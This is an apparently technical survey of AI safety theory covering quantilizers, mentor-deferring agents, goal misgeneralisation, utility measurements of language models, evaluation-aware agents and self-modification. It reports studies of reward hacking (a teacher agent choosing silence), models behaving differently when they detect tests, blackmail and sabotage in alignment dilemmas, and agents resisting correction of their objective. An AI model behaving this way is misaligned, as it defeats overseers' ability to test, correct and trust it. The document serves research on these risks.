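A guarantee for one action doesn't carry over to a sequence of them. Suppose a drone flies twenty short legs and, under the base policy, is equally likely to drift slightly left or right on each. Drifting left on all twenty would take it over a motorway, which happens about once in a million flights. If the written objective scores left slightly higher and the drone quantilizes each leg with q = 0.5, it drifts left every time. A left drift on any one leg is only twice as likely as before, but the chance of reaching the motorway has gone from one in a million to certainty.

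The drone could quantilize whole flights instead, which would keep the chance to at most two in a million. But it would then be choosing only from the better half of all flights, however long they were. A 0.1-quantilizer over a whole month's work is about as selective as someone who watches ten sample months and picks the best.

If the harm on each step doesn't depend on what happens on the others, the agent can quantilize each step separately and the total harm is still at most $1/q$ times the base policy's. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends this assumption to environments with finitely many states and gives an algorithm that finds the quantilizing policy in polynomial time, so quantilizing isn't fundamentally harder to compute than ordinary maximising.

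An even easier method for a single choice is to draw ten actions from the base policy and take the one with the highest written score. An action can't be chosen unless it was drawn, so its probability rises at most tenfold. The drone would drop its parcel on a cyclist 0.996% of the time.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that weaker optimisation would generally reduce performance significantly, because the restriction applies to everything the agent does, and expresses doubt that the added safety is worth that loss. That seems right for long tasks on which people perform poorly. But on the drone's single choice, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 was worth twice as much to people as the base policy.

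### When the trusted policy is learned

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking at random from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten, and then raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. The usual answer is to train a model to imitate people. But this only limits the quantilizer's harm to $1/q$ times the model's, and the model may do things that no person would.

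Suppose a human operator would never drop a parcel on a cyclist, but a model of the operator gives this a probability of 0.1% because its training data is too limited to rule it out. A 0.1-quantilizer built on the model can take an action with up to ten times the probability the model gives it. It can therefore drop a parcel on a cyclist 1% of the time, even though ten times the operator's true probability is zero.

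*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that this problem can persist however much data the model has. The proof concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that might describe how people behave, and gives shorter programs more weight. One kind of program behaves exactly as people have so far, but switches to maximising the written objective once some event E has happened. If E has never happened, the data can't rule this program out. If the switch takes an extra 30 bits to write, the program keeps at least 2<sup>−30</sup> of the weight of the same program without the switch.

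That probability is tiny, but the KL penalty that language model developers use may not protect against it. If the base policy gives a behaviour probability $p$, a policy that follows it for certain has a KL divergence of $\ln(1/p)$, which is about 21 for $p$ = 2<sup>−30</sup>. An agent allowed a total KL divergence of 21 over its lifetime could wait for E and then maximise the written objective for ever. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have yet to happen, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest remaining event grows extremely slowly. A 0.1-quantilizer over a whole lifetime would be safer, since its KL divergence is at most ln 10, or about 2.3, but it would hardly optimise at all.

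They also tried a small version of this with the language model Mixtral. An agent played a teacher, Mixtral played the student, and the reward was how positive the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. With a KL budget of 20 for each conversation, the agent learned to say nothing so that the student would say nothing back. The first few silences used most of the budget. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so staying silent used very little more. A judge model preferred the original Mixtral's teaching 89% of the time.

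With a budget of 10, the agent also moved towards silence. That budget is enough for the agent to always do something that the base policy does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers repeatedly say nothing even that often, so the agent had probably moved further from people than from the model of them. The experiment supports the argument's claim that switching to simple behaviour uses little of the budget, but it doesn't show that maximising a reward is simple enough for the same to apply.

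One proposed remedy is an AI that imitates a human. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model of the human gives that action. The remaining probability is the chance that it asks for help instead.

| | Usual action | Fly home | Drop on a cyclist | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% | – |
| Model 2 | 45% | 54.8% | 0.2% | – |
| Model 3 | 55% | 45% | 0% | – |
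| Pessimistic imitator | 45% | 45% | 0% | 10% |

If one of the plausible models is correct, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the human does. Any limit on how far an agent departs from the imitator then also limits how far it departs from the human. The imitator asks for help less often as it learns. However, nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of it. Training several networks and comparing them might be a start, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe could occur, because all the networks might miss the same possibility.

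### The Golden Handcuffs agent

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses a similar kind of pessimism to decide when an agent should hand over control. It starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learning agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, and gives a starting weight of 2<sup>−n</sup> to an environment that takes $n$ bits to describe. It updates these weights by Bayes's rule and takes whichever action has the highest expected discounted reward. No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to evaluate infinitely many programs.

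Ebtekar and Cohen change what AIXI believes about rewards. The real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also includes environments that give rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number chosen by the designer. After a long run of good rewards, the agent therefore believes it has little to gain from trying something new and a great deal to lose.

Suppose L is 1,000 and values are scaled so that a constant reward of 0.9 is worth 0.9. The agent's routine gives a reward of 0.9, but the agent sees a 0.01% chance that the routine will lead to −1,000 forever, so the routine is worth about 0.8. A new scheme would give a reward of 1, but the agent knows less about it and sees a 0.2% chance of −1,000. The scheme is worth 0.998 × 1 − 0.002 × 1,000 = −1.002, so the agent sticks to its routine.

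The agent also has one or more mentors, which are trusted policies such as human operators. At step $t$ it does the following, unless a mentor is already in control:

1. If the best expected value it can find is −1 or less, it lets a mentor choose the action. This is the safety trigger.
2. With probability $t^{-1/3}$, it hands control to a randomly chosen mentor for $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps, so that it can learn from what the mentor does.
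3. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest expected value.

The learning periods become rarer but longer. With γ = 0.99, they take up about 70% of the agent's time around its millionth step and about 4% around its trillionth.

### What the regret theorem compares

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually earns about as much reward as its best mentor would. Let $V_t^{\text{agent}}$ be the agent's expected value from step $t$ onwards, and $V_t^{\text{mentor}}$ the best expected value of any mentor with at least a probability $\epsilon$ of selection. Let $w_\mu$ be the prior weight of the true environment. Then over the first $T$ steps

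$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\big(0,\,V_t^{\text{mentor}}-V_t^{\text{agent}}\big)^2\;\le\;T^{2/3}\Big[\frac{\ln T}{4(1-\gamma)}+\frac{4(L+2)^2}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac1{w_\mu}+6(L+1)^2\Big]+\dots$$

where the dots stand for terms that grow more slowly. The right-hand side grows more slowly than $T$, so the average shortfall goes to zero.

The value on both sides is written reward, so this theorem is about competence, not safety. The comparison also starts from the agent's situation at step $t$. If the drone has already broken its propellers, the mentor would do badly from there too, and the shortfall is zero. Ruling out the broken propellers requires the safety theorem.

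### Why the agent is never first

Let E be any event that a program can recognise from the record of the agent's actions, observations and rewards, and let $K(E)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that does so. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that there is a constant $C$, the same for every event, such that if

$$L\;\ge\;2^{K(E)+C}$$

then the agent's own policy never brings about E until a mentor has done so.

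The proof uses the same open-mindedness that made the ideal imitator dangerous. Among the environments in the prior are some that match everything seen so far but pay −L for ever once E happens. Suppose that adding this twist takes 10 extra bits. Until E happens, no evidence can count against the twist, so the agent gives it a probability of at least 2<sup>−10</sup>. The value of any action that brings about E is then at most

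$$(1-2^{-10})\times 1-2^{-10}\times L$$

which is −1 when L is 2,047. If some other action is worth more than −1, the agent prefers that one. If none is, the safety trigger hands the step to a mentor. Either way, the agent doesn't bring about E itself.

The designer doesn't have to describe E, or even think of it, because choosing L covers every event with a short enough description. The proof also doesn't depend on what the rewards are for, so a drone rewarded for hitting cyclists would have the same guarantee.

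It would lose some of it once a mentor had hit one. The general version of the theorem is that the agent's own policy can bring about E for the $n$th time only if

$$n\,\log_2^2(n+1)\;>\;L\cdot 2^{-K(E)-C}.$$

If L is 1,000 times the minimum, the agent itself can't cause E before E's 37th occurrence. After that, the theorem doesn't limit how often the agent causes E. A quantilizer limits how often the agent does something that people occasionally do, like the drone's rare action, whereas Golden Handcuffs prevents things that the mentors never do.

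### How long the mentors stay in charge

A larger L covers more events, but it also makes the agent quicker to give up control. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of steps on which the safety trigger applies, over the agent's whole life, is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac1{w_\mu}.$$

Suppose a designer wants to exclude every event that takes up to 100 bits to describe. That is about as much information as twelve typed characters, which isn't much for a program that would have to recognise something like "a parcel hits a cyclist" from camera images. L must then be at least 2<sup>C</sup> × 2<sup>100</sup>, where 2<sup>C</sup> is the constant and 2<sup>100</sup> is about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>. If γ is 0.99 and the true environment takes 1,000 bits to describe, ln(1/w<sub>μ</sub>) is about 693. Even without the constant, the limit is 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> × 100 × 693, or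 about 10<sup>35</sup> steps. At one step a second, this is about 10<sup>17</sup> times the age of the universe.

The limit of 10<sup>35</sup> deferrals is an upper bound, not a prediction, because it assumes that every deferral happens at the smallest probability that could cause one. The safety trigger applies only when L times the (discounted) probability of a negative reward is at least 1, and these probabilities add up to at most 100 × 693 = 69,300 over the agent's life. If the agent saw at least a 1% chance of a negative reward each time it deferred, it could defer at most about 7 million times.

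But the safety theorem also implies a lower limit. A very short program can recognise the event E that the agent takes an action. E happens for the $n$th time at step $n$, so by the general formula the agent's own policy can't act at step $n$ until $n\log_2^2(n+1)$ is large enough. The table uses an assumed 10 bits for recognising E, though the exact number depends on the programming language.

| Longest description covered | Mentors choose every action for at least | Upper limit on safety deferrals (times 2<sup>C</sup>) |
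|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 37 steps | 7 × 10<sup>10</sup> |
| 40 bits | 2.4 million steps | 8 × 10<sup>16</sup> |
| 100 bits | 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> steps | 9 × 10<sup>34</sup> |

With a 100-bit guarantee, the agent therefore behaves just like its mentors for longer than anyone could wait. This is because "everything changes at step $n$" is as simple a hypothesis as many of the disasters the designer wants to avoid, and the agent takes both seriously. The regret theorem takes even longer to have any effect. With the same L and a single mentor, its bound is larger than $T$ until about step 10<sup>191</sup>, so until then it doesn't rule out the largest possible shortfall at every step.

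The safety theorem still holds, and the agent is safe throughout if its mentors are. But these bounds can't give designers both useful autonomy and broad coverage. To get both, designers would need a prior that gives substantial weight to disasters without giving equal weight to the possibility that the date alone triggers one.

### What the guarantee assumes

The agent's prior has to contain the true environment. If it doesn't, $w_\mu$ is 0, and the limits on regret and deferrals become infinite. Even AIXI's prior, which includes everything a program could simulate, would leave out the true environment if AIXI were part of the world it acts in, as real agents are. That environment would contain AIXI's own hardware, so simulating it would require carrying out AIXI's calculations, which no program can do. A practical agent would have a much narrower prior, so the assumption would be a substantial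 claim about the world, such as that the agent's traffic model covers every way cars can move.

The proof of the safety theorem doesn't use this assumption. It needs only a prior that includes a version of each environment with every possible twist. This is an improvement on the agent's closest predecessor, from *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020). That agent lists its world models from most to least probable until their combined probability reaches β, then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across them. It defers to a mentor if that value is 0, or if a randomly sampled guess suggests that the mentor would do much better.

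Cohen and Hutter prove that this agent probably never causes an event for the first time. The probability of failure is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w_\mu}$$

where $c_E$ is the prior weight of the true environment with the twist that rewards stop after E, relative to the version without it. If $c_E$ is 2<sup>−100</sup> and $w_\mu$ is 2<sup>−1,000</sup>, keeping this below 1% means that the world models must cover all but about 10<sup>−333</sup> of the agent's beliefs. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting a mentor act for a long time first, so that the true environment gains weight before the agent takes over. They also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, but not how soon.

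Both designs need a mentor who knows a safe action whenever the agent hands over control, though the mentor doesn't have to recognise every catastrophe. This may be hard, because the mentor inherits whatever situation the agent has created. For example, a pilot who never crashes from a normal approach may still crash if a drone hands over control between two power lines. A mentor may also be unable to stop a successor that the agent has built without the same constraints.

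The agent plans as though it will never yield to a mentor, much like the agents with utility indifference that had no reason to keep their off switches working. Ebtekar and Cohen expect their agent to be more robust because the trigger is internal. The safety theorem also rules out removing the mentor's radio link if no mentor has ever done it and the event's description is short enough.

Neither design distinguishes good novelty from bad. If no mentor has delivered a thousand parcels in a day, and a short program can detect that many deliveries, the agent won't do so either. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more adventurous mentors, if formal verification can show that they are safe.

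### Versions that a computer could run

Cohen and Hutter's agent can use a prior restricted to environments that a program can simulate within set limits on time and memory. The theorem then covers events that a program can check within similar limits. The restriction makes the agent computable in principle, but the agent is practical only with very simple sets of world models.

Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks will do better, since some evidence suggests that trained networks favour simple explanations, as AIXI's prior does. Other researchers have trained pessimistic reward models for language models. But the safety proof requires more than a general preference for simplicity. To exclude a 100-bit event, a network would have to assign a probability of around 2<sup>−100</sup> to a disaster that has never appeared in its data. If it assigned 2<sup>−200</sup> instead, the possible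 loss would hardly affect its choices and the mentor wouldn't take over. No realistic amount of training data could reveal which probability the network had learned.

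## Whether a trained network is the agent in the theorem

Nobody can tell from training data exactly what probability a network gives to a disaster, and the network's objective is just as hard to determine. The theorems so far concern an agent that maximises a given function, but developers don't write such an agent when they train a neural network. They let the network attempt sample tasks, score its actions with the reward function, and use an algorithm to adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that high-scoring actions become more likely. They repeat this until the scores are good enough. The reward function is part of the training program, and no step of training installs it in the network as a goal.

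For example, suppose a company trains a drone in a simulator where every customer has put a yellow mat on the driveway. A network that looks for the customer's driveway and one that looks for yellow mats both earn 10 on every flight, so the rewards don't favour either. On a real street, the drone that looks for mats may drop a parcel on a yellow road marking, which is worth −20. A trained network may also have no goal in any useful sense, only a large collection of reactions that scored well in the simulator.

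### The right reward and the wrong goal

The mat-seeking drone is an example of goal misgeneralisation. In new situations, the drone competently pursues a goal its designers didn't intend, even though the reward was correct on every training flight. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defined the problem and demonstrated it in simple video games. In one, CoinRun, the agent earned reward by reaching a coin, which was always at the end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. More varied training levels helped agents tell the source of reward from things that merely accompanied it.

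Making the agent more capable doesn't necessarily help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from ordinary incompetence, such as a drone crashing on unfamiliar streets. A better model of flight would prevent some crashes, but it would also help the mat-seeking drone reach the wrong mat. InstructGPT gave competent answers to questions about how to commit crimes, which its developers hadn't intended. The paper mentions a conjecture that this may have been caused by the goal the model learned rather than by a mistake in the reward.

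A rare training case may not correct the goal. Suppose the mat is on the road in one training flight out of 1,000. A drone that always finds the driveway averages 10 per flight, and the mat-seeking drone averages 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × (−20) = 9.97. A developer who stops training when the average is within 0.05 of the best possible could end up with either drone.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation can happen when training approximately maximises the average in this way, but not when it approximately minimises the largest expected regret. The mat-seeking drone loses 30 on the rare flight, so the second kind of training would rule it out. In the paper's grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust to goal misgeneralisation than training on random levels, although they didn't always find the policy that the theorem describes.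 These methods also need a simulator that can produce a level with the mat in the wrong place.

### How well a utility function fits a language model

Even if training doesn't install the reward function as a goal, a network's choices might still fit some other utility function. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this on 23 language models. They described 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and a 10% fall in global poverty, and made each model choose between pairs of them. They usually asked each question ten times and presented the two outcomes in both orders.

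They then gave each outcome $x$ an average utility $m_x$ and a variance $v_x$, which allows for inconsistent answers, and chose the values that best fit the model's choices. The probability that the model prefers $x$ to $y$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_x-m_y}{\sqrt{v_x+v_y}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve is below $z$. If the average utilities are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, the model prefers the better outcome 84% of the time.

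Larger models fit the theorem's description of an agent better. If a model answered at random, its preferences would form a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, like the program's preferences among charging slots. In the largest models, this happened in fewer than 1% of sets. The utility larger models gave a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its possible outcomes, as the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

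The fitted preferences don't all have the form that the safety theorems assume. GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and a larger sum later fit hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward falls steeply at first and then more slowly. Suppose an agent divides the value of a sum by 1 + n if it arrives in n months. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,500 next month, because 1,500/2 is 750. If both payments are a year further away, they are worth about 77 and 107, so it prefers the $1,500. When the year has passed, it will switch to the $1,000. An agent with a fixed discount factor γ never reverses its preference this way, so theorems that assume a fixed γ don't cover an agent that discounts hyperbolically.

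The experiments can't establish completeness either. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference, and they got a much better fit by averaging over both orders. But a model with a gap in its preferences might answer the same way. To tell the difference, someone would have to improve one outcome slightly and see whether the model then chose it consistently, as with the flight path that saved an eleventh minute.

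### Newer models, and choices with consequences

These results come from older models, but later studies have found similar patterns. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then start the one they chose. More capable models again had fewer cycles and stronger preferences. Several models strongly favoured the option in a particular position, and Wang and colleagues corrected for this statistically.

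Some of the preferences were hard to explain from the training rewards. For example, models were more likely to choose the shorter version of a task when it was tedious than when it was creative, although developers often reward models for doing tedious work. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. Such questions scored 310 points lower on the Elo scale (used for chess ratings), so a model would choose one over an otherwise similar question only about 14% of the time.

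Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the utility measurements on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The fitted functions correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit. Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. They asked each model for essays, translations and other texts, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its text won a competition. AI judges compared 8,400 pairs of texts, each pairing one written for a high-utility outcome with one written for a low-utility outcome.

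The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could write better, since texts won 76.8% of the time when the prompt urged them to make an effort. An agent that maximised the fitted function would have made that effort whenever a preferred outcome depended on it.

Texts written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against texts with no cause attached, so what the sponsor would fund did affect the work. This is some evidence that the models treated the sponsor as real, but it might have been a trained reaction to harmful topics. The experiment therefore doesn't settle why the preferences failed to motivate the models. It does show that a function can predict a model's choices between outcomes without predicting how hard the model works to bring them about.

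### Preferences that change with the task

Critics also question whether a model has a single utility function. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) cites earlier work in which small changes in wording affected models' answers more than the differences between preferences did. But Mazeika and colleagues' method is less sensitive to wording. GPT-4o's utilities barely changed when they rephrased the question, translated it into other languages or put unrelated software logs before it.

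In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) changed the task instead. They asked five models to choose between the same outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. The ranking of 50 outcomes was very stable, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For a typical pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one context as in another. When writing the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing a human death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. In three of the other contexts, it didn't do so for any region.

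Some of the larger changes in these ratios may mean little, because a ratio is very sensitive when one utility is close to zero. Even so, a change of 2.47 times would break some guarantees. In Nayebi's example of a five-part utility function, the weight on waiting for approval was 20 and had to be more than 12. If a new task divided that weight by 2.47 relative to the others, it would fall to 8.1 and the proof would no longer apply. A designer could describe the model with a larger utility function that takes the task as an input. But every policy maximises some such function, so the theorem would still need to be about that particular one.

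Two other papers give similar evidence. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) gives models a description of what someone wants in a flight, an apartment or a hotel room, and finds that no single utility function in dollars can account for their answers to different types of question. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model's choices can vary with the persona it adopts and how it reasons, and that the preferences researchers elicit don't always predict later behaviour.

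### Why behaviour can't settle the objective

Even if a network behaved stably, its objective would remain uncertain. Suppose two drones wait for approval on every test flight, one because the dispatcher's decision gives it information, as in the off-switch game, and the other because waiting earns it a large reward, as in Nayebi's design. As long as every test has a competent dispatcher, the drones' records are identical. A dispatcher who approved flights by tossing a coin would reveal the difference, because only the second drone would still have a reason to wait. Testers could add such a flight, but other pairs of objectives would lead to different behaviour only in untested situations.

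The problem is worse if an agent can recognise a test. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, calls an agent evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on a signal correlated with testing. He proves that, under stated assumptions about what agents can do and testers can observe, passing a finite set of tests doesn't identify an agent's objective, because explanations of its behaviour with different objectives can give every possible set of results the same probability.

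For any safe drone policy, there could be another that copies it whenever a test-field marker is visible and looks for yellow mats otherwise. If the marker is visible on every test flight, testers can't distinguish the two policies, however many flights they run. If each test flight had a 1% chance of lacking the marker, 300 flights would have a 95% chance of including at least one without it. Testers can therefore learn more by making tests resemble ordinary use, but they have to know which signals the agent might be using.

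Santos-Grueiro also used ordinary supervised training to make a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, comply perfectly when a prompt clearly indicated an evaluation. The model behaved differently when the prompt only implied the same intention. The experiment shows that such models are easy to make, but not that developers make them by accident. Santos-Grueiro still considers tests useful for finding failures and measuring compliance in the situations they cover.

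He suggests that evaluators would also need information from inside the system. For language models, one source is the reasoning they write before answering, but this is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another source is the network's internal activity, from which Mazeika and colleagues could predict a large model's utilities with a simple formula. Their result shows that the network contains information about how it ranks outcomes, but not that this information controls what it does in every situation.

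### How far alignment training carries over

Developers can also train a model to behave well, then test it in situations unlike its training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this kind, using fictional dilemmas in which an AI could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. At the time of Claude 4, nearly all of Anthropic's training against harmful behaviour used chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that this had been enough for models that mostly chatted, but not for models that acted using tools.

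They compared several sets of additional training data for Claude Sonnet 4:

| Additional training data | Approximate size | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI in similar dilemmas behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, but the AI also discusses its ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More data of this kind | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
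| An AI advises people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

(Tokens are the words and parts of words that a language model processes.)

Examples of good behaviour in situations nearly identical to the test had surprisingly little effect unless they included reasons. Training on such dilemmas also failed to reduce misbehaviour in separate audits, so it could make a model look safer on the test without making it much safer elsewhere. The advice data, which were much less like the test, produced the best overall result in the audits. Irrelevant details could also affect behaviour, as in one test where Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude.

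Lindsey judged in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The forum post *Returning to ARC* calls the available tools for controlling how models generalise "very crude".

The evidence is more encouraging for problems that researchers can already measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten such problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods outperformed those from 28 experienced human researchers. They also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't optimised for, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. This is consistent with Lindsey's assessment, because a problem with several good benchmarks is easier to train against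 than one nobody has described.

These studies all measure how often a model misbehaves in a sample of situations. They can show that one training method is better than another, but not that a model always maximises a function, which is the assumption in the theorem.

### Is an approximate maximiser close enough?

Many theorems still hold if the agent makes small errors. In Nayebi's single-round example, the margin for waiting was 16 points, so a network that always came within 15 points of the best score would always wait. Many of the inconsistent choices in the language model experiments are probably between outcomes that the model values almost equally, so choosing the worse one loses little value. If larger models keep becoming more consistent, they should approximate the theorem's agent more closely.

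The difficulty is the word "always", because in Mazeika and colleagues' formula, a model whose utility for one outcome is three standard deviations higher than for another still chooses the worse one about once in 740 times. If its errors are independent, it has a 74% chance of making at least one such choice in 1,000. Even rare cycles in its preferences are a problem, since a trader needs only one to exploit the model. With 500 outcomes there are about 20.7 million sets of three, so if 1% of them were cyclic, there would be about 207,000 cycles.

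Errors may also be systematic. The mat-seeking drone comes within 0.03 of the best average in training, but it makes the same mistake every time the mat is on the road. So an approximate maximiser is close enough if its largest possible error is smaller than the theorem's margin. The experiments on language models measure average consistency, which doesn't limit the largest error.

### What would make the theorem apply

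One way to justify applying a theorem is to prove a limit on the network's error for every possible input. If a system has only a few thousand possible inputs, a computer can check them all. But there are about 10<sup>24,082</sup> possible greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels, so a verifier has to check whole ranges of images at once. So far, this works only for fairly small networks or narrow properties. Nobody has proved such a limit for a leading language model.

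Another way is to prove that the network's internal calculations amount to maximising the function. This would require understanding large networks far more completely than anyone does now, and two of the main teams working towards that understanding have changed direction. Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey describes a similar shift at Anthropic, towards research that could help with safety within about 18 months.

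Designers can avoid both problems by writing a decision procedure that explicitly contains the utility function. A program that lists the available actions, calculates the expected utility of each and takes the highest-scoring one is the agent in the theorem, relative to its own world model. This is practical today for small planning problems. If a trained network supplies the utilities or predictions, its errors become errors in the written objective or the world model, and maximizing may lead the program to the cases where those errors are largest.

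*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) gives a small example of an explicit procedure. (The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton has proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts.) In Balogh's simulated world, an agent earns rewards for its own task, but people sometimes get thirsty and need clean water within two steps. A trained network grades each action from 0 to 1 according to the worst harm that might become unavoidable after it. A fixed rule then blocks every action graded below 0.5. If all the actions are below 0.5, the rule instead allows only those with the highest grade. The agent chooses the permitted action it values most.

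Suppose the water is poisoned and two steps remain:

| Action | Grade | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|
| Give the person the water | 0 | no |
| Continue its own task | 0.2 | no |
| Do a faster version of its own task | 0.2 | no |
| Replace the water | 1 | yes |

If the agent continues its own task, it does no immediate harm but leaves too little time to replace the water and deliver it. The agent therefore replaces the water, however large its reward for the task. A fixed penalty for harm couldn't guarantee this if the reward had no limit.

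The network needs to grade only 27 types of situation and action, so Balogh can check every one. The same 27 grades apply whether the world has two people or a hundred. In 486 test episodes, the protected agents caused no avoidable harm. The proof assumes that the agent correctly predicts what each action leads to, that it is told exactly which of the 27 types applies, and that later training can't alter the grades in a way that changes what the rule permits. The proof doesn't cover worlds that Balogh hasn't specified.

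Balogh leaves to later work the task of training a network to recognise the same request in different words. A delivery drone would need a similar network to tell from a camera image whether it was above a driveway or a road. If that network had learned to look for yellow mats instead of driveways, the rule would permit a drop on a road with a yellow mat on it.

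## Successors, self-modification and what cannot be decided

Balogh's proof assumes that later training can't change what the safety rule permits. An agent that can rewrite its own program, or build another agent, might undo any of the safeguards described so far. A safety proof for such an agent also has to cover its successors.

### Why a maximiser keeps its utility function

One argument suggests that an AI will at least keep its utility function when it modifies itself. A drone that maximises deliveries would make fewer of them if its goal changed, so it has a reason not to change it. Omohundro argued this informally in 2008, and Hibbard proved a version of it in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011).

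At each step, Hibbard's agent chooses both an action and the program that will make the next choice. No other program could do strictly better after any observation, because it too would have to choose an action and a next program, and the present program already picks the best such pair. The proof assumes that the discount factor is constant, that nothing in the environment can read or alter the program, and that the agent switches programs only for a strict improvement.

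*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows that the result depends on how the agent evaluates a change. Suppose a drone earns an average of 0.8 per step from deliveries and has a discount factor of 0.9, so continuing to deliver is worth 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8. It could replace its utility function with one that gives 1 at every step whatever happens. It would then stop delivering.

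| Type of agent | How it evaluates the change | Keep the function | Replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the function it will have afterwards | 8 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its current function, assuming it will go on acting as it does now | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | By its current function, predicting how the changed drone will act | 8 | 0 |

The hedonistic drone replaces its utility function. The ignorant drone is indifferent to such changes, so it might damage itself by accident. Only the realistic drone has a reason to keep its utility function.

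Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts out optimal stays optimal by its original utility function. Suppose the drone could switch to a version that, after some observation, would act worse by that function. The drone gives every observation a nonzero probability, so switching has a lower expected utility than staying the same, and an optimal drone doesn't switch. The same argument applies at every later step. The drone may still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster.

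The drone could keep its utility function and still fake its evidence. If its utility counts confirmation messages, it could send them to itself. To prevent this, Hibbard defines utility by the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. In one example, the agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts a variable in its environment. It averages 0.875 if it watches the variable and 0.5 if it feeds itself fake observations, so it chooses to watch the variable.

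The theorem also requires perfect rationality. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that it fails for agents that sometimes choose badly, or whose values, world model or discount factor are slightly wrong. Self-modification can then make performance deteriorate exponentially, and an aligned agent can gradually become misaligned. For example, if a drone accepts 100 updates that each lower its performance by 1%, it keeps 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%, of its original performance.

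### The same argument protects a wrong objective

Suppose the drone's designers forgot to include cyclists in its utility function and now want to add them. The corrected drone would fly more slowly near cyclists and earn 0.7 per step by the old function, for a total of 7. The current drone evaluates the correction by the old function, so it expects to lose 1 unit and would give up almost that much to prevent the update. If the old function had been right and an intruder were trying to install a worse one, the same resistance would protect people.

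Everitt and colleagues' theorem covers only changes that the agent makes to itself, but they expect a realistic agent to resist correction for the same reason. They also expect it to stop exploring if exploring lowers its expected score. If its designers teach it values by replacing its utility function as new data arrive, it also has a reason to stop learning. The drone in the off-switch game avoids this last problem because its utility function, the dispatcher's utility, stays the same and only its estimate of that utility changes.

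### Löb's theorem

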